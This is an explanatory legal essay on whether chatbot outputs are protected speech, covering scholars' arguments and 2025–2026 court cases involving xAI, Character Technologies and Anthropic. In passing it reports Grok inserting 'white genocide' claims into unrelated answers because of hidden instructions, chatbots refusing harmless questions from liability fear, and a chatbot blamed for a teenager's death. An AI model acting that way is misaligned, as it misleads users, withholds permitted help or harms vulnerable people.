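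CDT and EFF describe the process in more detail in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in the Florida case. Developers pay people to rate a model's draft answers, and could, for example, instruct them to prefer answers that criticise abortion. Developers also write hidden instructions for the finished chatbot. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions because programmers had told it to emphasise them.

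The best reply is to accept some of these examples. Kate Crawford, a communication scholar, proposes in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that courts borrow the US Copyright Office's approach to AI-generated work and ask how much a person contributed to the output and how predictably it followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would easily pass this test, but a campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to write and post thousands of attack messages would fail. Grok's instructions would probably pass, and a long conversation that no developer planned or foresaw would probably fail, though Crawford does not discuss either case.

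Barthold objects that nobody can say how much choice is enough. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and a photographer relies on the camera to make most of the image. The camera is a weak example, though, because the Supreme Court addressed that question in 1884. As Crawford recounts, it held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose and costume. But copyright is an imperfect model for free speech because it does not protect facts. A telephone directory can lack copyright even though the government could not ban its publication.

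Barthold also writes that "the owner of the lamp is the master of the genie." He means that companies are responsible for the expression in their models, but the remark also fits Cohen's thesis that speech rights follow ownership. One could infer from that thesis that editorial control would give the strongest speech claim to whoever can afford to train a model, and little claim to the people whose writing it was trained on. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), Yiyang Mei expects courts to protect both AI-generated content and platforms' editorial decisions. But she thinks the Supreme Court's shift since the 1970s, from the free circulation of information to editorial autonomy, is separating the First Amendment from its democratic purposes.

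### Listeners without a speaker

Barthold considers the right to receive information his strongest argument, because it does not require a human speaker. He relies on cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was expecting a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. The Supreme Court based its decision on his rights as a reader, so it did not matter whether the Chinese publisher had rights of its own.

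A state could answer that regulating chatbot developers leaves people free to read whatever the chatbots produce. Barthold responds with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that he knew its contents. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would have less to read. Developers who fear liability may similarly make their chatbots refuse harmless questions.

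Crawford replies that the speakers in all the cases about listeners were people. She mentions a recent ruling that the right to listen does not include listening to captive monkeys. She also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that social media users may sue over the censorship of anyone whose posts they would like to read. But that case was about who can sue, and it left room for listeners with a specific connection to the speaker. CDT and EFF point out that someone who asks a chatbot a question has such a connection, which makes the user more like Lamont than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

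A more serious objection draws on Jack Balkin's *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), which argues that when the speech interests of digital companies and their users conflict, First Amendment rights will mostly help the companies. Balkin expects them to use those rights against regulation, including laws meant to protect users' own speech and privacy. He was writing about businesses such as broadband providers, search engines and social media platforms, so applying his argument to chatbots extends it. The Florida lawsuit fits the argument well because, as FIRE notes, Character Technologies relied only on its users' rights, and it did so against a mother who blamed its chatbot for the death of her son, who had used it.

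Balkin expects reformers to try to move these disputes out of constitutional law and into statutes and agency rules, much as courts stopped treating economic regulation as a constitutional matter after the New Deal. But the interests of companies and users do not always conflict. A New York bill, S7263, would bar chatbots from giving substantive answers that amount to unlicensed legal or medical practice. The companies would lose business, and people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose a source of help. A court could separate cases where these interests conflict from cases where they align by asking whether a law protects users from a company or decides for them what they may know.

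### What officials could do with unprotected outputs

FIRE and EFF also warn about what could happen if courts held that AI outputs are not speech. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) raises the possibility of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. FIRE asks whether the government could make every AI system omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, or whether incumbents could stop AI from writing campaign material for their challengers. Barthold points to President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". The order covers only models the federal government uses, which he thinks may make it constitutional, but he asks readers to imagine it applied to everyone.

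This is a good reason not to exclude outputs from the First Amendment entirely, but it does not require courts to treat every output as the developer's speech. Paper and ink are not speech, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Bambauer's motive test would work similarly. A ban on chatbot outputs that criticise the president would fail it whether or not those outputs are speech, while a rule against designing a companion app to keep children online all night might not trigger it.

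The warning also covers only government control. With Grok's "white genocide" answers, a private company decided what millions of people would read, and the First Amendment does not restrict companies. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that laws to stop AI from helping with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemic viruses will have to limit what models output. If those outputs are protected speech, he warns, the laws will face the most demanding judicial review.

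### Liability for protected speech

The law professor Daniel Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, agrees with Barthold that AI outputs don't need a human author to be protected. He argues that the First Amendment covers anonymous pamphlets and video game dialogue because they communicate something. But in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, he says that much regulation would survive. A person defamed by a chatbot could still sue, and states could still punish incitement, true threats and obscenity. Rules on data collection, transparency and age verification would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, which a well-designed law can pass.

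FIRE even uses defamation law to support its case. It argues that defamation requires a false statement, so if a chatbot's words are not speech, nobody can sue for defamation over them.

Lyons's position removes much of the dispute, but not the part that matters most to bereaved families, who usually claim that a company was negligent or sold a defective product. Lyons thinks such a claim depends on what the chatbot said, whatever the lawyers call it, so it would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. That seems right for a claim that a particular message caused a death, but it is less persuasive for a claim that the company never checked users' ages, since Lyons expects content-neutral age checks to face a less demanding test.

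Supporters of First Amendment protection also disagree about disclosure rules. A Florida bill would have required companion chatbots to remind children every hour that the chatbots are not human. Lyons would probably expect intermediate scrutiny for a rule like this, while Barthold wants strict scrutiny.

### Where the two sides part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the government may not ban chatbots from criticising it, and that some harmful outputs should lead to liability. They still disagree about three things:

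1. **Whether design choices express anything.** Barthold, FIRE and EFF find a developer's message in training data, ratings and guardrails. Crawford would protect an output only if it follows predictably from what a person chose to say.
2. **Whose interest the right serves.** Its defenders say that it belongs to users as much as to companies. Balkin's argument implies that companies will invoke it against laws meant to protect those users.
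3. **Whether government or corporate control is the greater danger.** FIRE and EFF worry most about officials who would dictate what AI may say. Critics of corporate power worry more that a few companies already do.

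## What courts did with AI companies' speech claims in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought free speech challenges to AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. By the end of November 2026, only the California judge had ruled on the free speech claim, and he had refused to block the law. Colorado had agreed to delay enforcement, and an appeals court had paused Minnesota's law without giving reasons.

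### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces all twelve topics from the court's opinion.

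The law covers both free and paid systems and has no exemption for small companies, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and described training datasets as valuable precisely because they are not public. The company argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its property and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

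On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked AB 2013 while the case proceeded. xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed. Bernal first asked whether the summaries were commercial speech, because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, usually applies strict scrutiny when a law compels other kinds of public statement. A summary of training data does not propose a sale, but Ninth Circuit precedent also treats a required disclosure as commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal thought the summaries did this. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data.

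xAI replied that the law's real purpose was to change what its models say. It quoted a legislative document that complained of data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal pointed out that these words came from a labour federation that supported the bill. The statute does not mention bias, and he found no sign in it of a plan to censor models.

He then applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test for business speech, because the Supreme Court has seldom used the more lenient *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, he thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

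Bernal added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later, since evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. His ruling depended partly on how little xAI had given him. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

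The summaries that companies have since posted could help either side. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI's is similarly general. Rivals can learn little from such summaries, which weakens the trade secret claim. But an illustrator can learn very little from them about whether xAI's Grok trained on her drawings, which makes it harder for California to prove that the law achieves much.

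### *X Corp. v. Bonta* and the Ninth Circuit appeal

Musk's social media company had won a similar case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in 2024. A California law required platforms to report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. It suggested that a state could still make platforms publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the problem as forcing companies to address politically fraught topics.

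On this reasoning, AB 2013 is easier to defend, because where a dataset came from is a question of fact. Its weakest part is the requirement that developers explain why they cleaned their data. A developer that filtered out racist text would have to give its reasons, which could closely resemble the reports in *X Corp.* Bernal did not discuss that possibility in the parts of his opinion about bias.

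xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. The company wants strict scrutiny, and says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. This is a fair question about a statute whose list of topics is expressly open-ended. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force, while the trial court had paused its own proceedings.

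Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. AI researchers argue in another brief, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data. Their argument addresses the gap Bernal saw in the evidence about whether the summaries are useful.

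The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, also supported the state. According to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Institute argues in its brief that technology companies control what the public can learn about generative AI, and that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate product information circulate. The Institute supports regulation with the same interest in receiving information that Barthold used against it. It adds that disclosure helps people as citizens as well as consumers. This may be true, but it is a risky argument for California, because the summaries look less like commercial speech the more they contribute to political debate.

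Cohen's article does not discuss training data, but her thesis suggests that a claim like xAI's would do well. The company says that it owns valuable information and that free speech law protects its decision to keep that information secret. So far the result does not fit her thesis, because Bernal gave more weight to consumers' interest in the information. A Ninth Circuit ruling that applied strict scrutiny would fit much better.

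### What the appeal could mean for AI safety laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The news site Transformer reports in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad win for xAI could threaten both laws and one in Illinois. LawAI, a research institute, warns that xAI's argument for limiting *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising would call the California and New York laws into question and could affect disclosure rules in finance.

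The danger depends on which test the Ninth Circuit adopts. Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, a state would have to defend the scope of its requirements with evidence, and under strict scrutiny it would probably lose. The court could also affirm Bernal's decision on narrow grounds, such as the thin record, and postpone choosing a test. A ruling would bind federal trial judges in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

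SB 53 is in some ways more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts, not judgments, and a risk assessment is a judgment. They cite another Ninth Circuit decision, which blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. It has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. Researchers also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a compulsory warning label on a chatbot would be hard to defend. A duty to publish a safety framework is easier to defend because the company describes its own plans in its own words. Such a framework is similar to the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state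 may make platforms publish.

A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the law and joined the nonprofit's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that a loss for California would close off a whole avenue of regulation. Even an unsuccessful suit can help a company if it delays a law while models keep improving.

### Colorado's agreed pause

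Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, applied to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those in hiring or lending. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate effects on protected groups. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, set out its free speech claim, which was that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' rights. xAI also relied on vagueness, interstate commerce and equal protection. It said Colorado was forcing developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" into their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*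 (2026).

The free speech claim had an obvious weakness, since a duty not to build a biased hiring tool looks a lot like the ban on hiring discrimination that Kennedy accepted in *Sorrell* as only an incidental burden on speech. xAI's best argument was probably that Colorado had taken one side of a political dispute by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

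The federal government took xAI's side. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump accused the Colorado law of forcing models to produce false results and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department moved to join the case on 24 April. Its press release, Justice Department (2026), describes an equal protection claim and does not mention free speech.

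No judge ruled on any of these claims. The parties asked for a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law or any replacement passed that session. The order lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction. On 14 May, the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the original law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Businesses must now tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and explain the decision if it goes against them. The person can then ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable.

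The lawsuit probably added pressure, but it is hard to say that it caused the repeal. The governor had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and he released a proposal in March 2026, before xAI sued. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the product of several years of negotiation. The suit more clearly led to the pause in enforcement. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October, although the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

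Moving from a duty of care to disclosure does not remove the free speech question, because a notice telling someone why a lender turned them down is also compelled speech. But the new law should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because such a notice is closely tied to a transaction and the law does not require businesses to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets.

The Colorado case supports Cohen's broader worry about deregulation more than her account of doctrine. A company avoided a regulation for months by making a constitutional claim that no court had accepted, but it also had other claims, a willing governor and the Justice Department's support.

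### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's HF 1606 took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars companies from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo did not. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows it (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued on 27 July and argued that the ban was overbroad and content-based.

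Judge Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had delayed for almost three months after the governor signed the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest favoured the state, but did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported. Courts normally consider the strength of a claim before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's case, but the order doesn't show which argument persuaded them.

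The law's strict liability may be its biggest problem. A company could owe the fine even if it had tried to block such images and did not know that a user had found a way around its controls. xAI could rely on *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, and argue that developers facing such fines would disable lawful image editing too. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is unsympathetic to Musk and to nudification apps, also argues that the law is not narrowly tailored. Minnesota could keep most of the ban and add a requirement that the company knew about the images or was reckless.

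*Kohls v. Bonta*, a case about election deepfakes, was a clearer free speech victory. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had used AI to make a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. He challenged a California law that let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. In August 2025, a federal judge in California applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down on the merits at summary judgment. Kohls's win doesn't fit Cohen's thesis well, because courts have long protected political satire whether or not the satirist owns anything valuable.

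### Chatbots and personalised feeds

FIRE, CDT and EFF filed their briefs in the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, claiming that it had been negligent and sold a defective product.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information. She also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. Because she left open whether the app's output was speech, she applied no level of scrutiny.

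The ruling let Garcia continue her case but did not establish that chatbot output is unprotected. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The case counts against a strong version of Cohen's thesis, since owning the system did not get Character Technologies an early dismissal. It also supports the distinction between design and message that Lyons's critics need.

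The Ninth Circuit used a related distinction in September 2025 in NetChoice's facial challenge to California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. The court declined to block the main restriction, partly because some feeds may only respond to users' behaviour and express nothing, a question *Moody* had left open. It did block a rule about displaying the number of likes. Individual platforms could still challenge the law as it applied to their own feeds, and litigation continued in 2026.

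### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Justice Department also filed in support of xAI in Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Meanwhile, the same administration was fighting Anthropic, which had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

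Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

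FIRE and EFF warned about this kind of government pressure. The First Amendment has long barred officials from punishing a company for its public positions, so a court can find retaliation without deciding whether training data, model weights or chatbot answers are protected expression.

Cohen's thesis doesn't explain either result. The California court protected Anthropic because of what it had said, not because of the information it owned, and the appeals court upheld a serious penalty against a leading AI developer. The second ruling resembles *Humanitarian Law Project*, which ownership does not explain well either.
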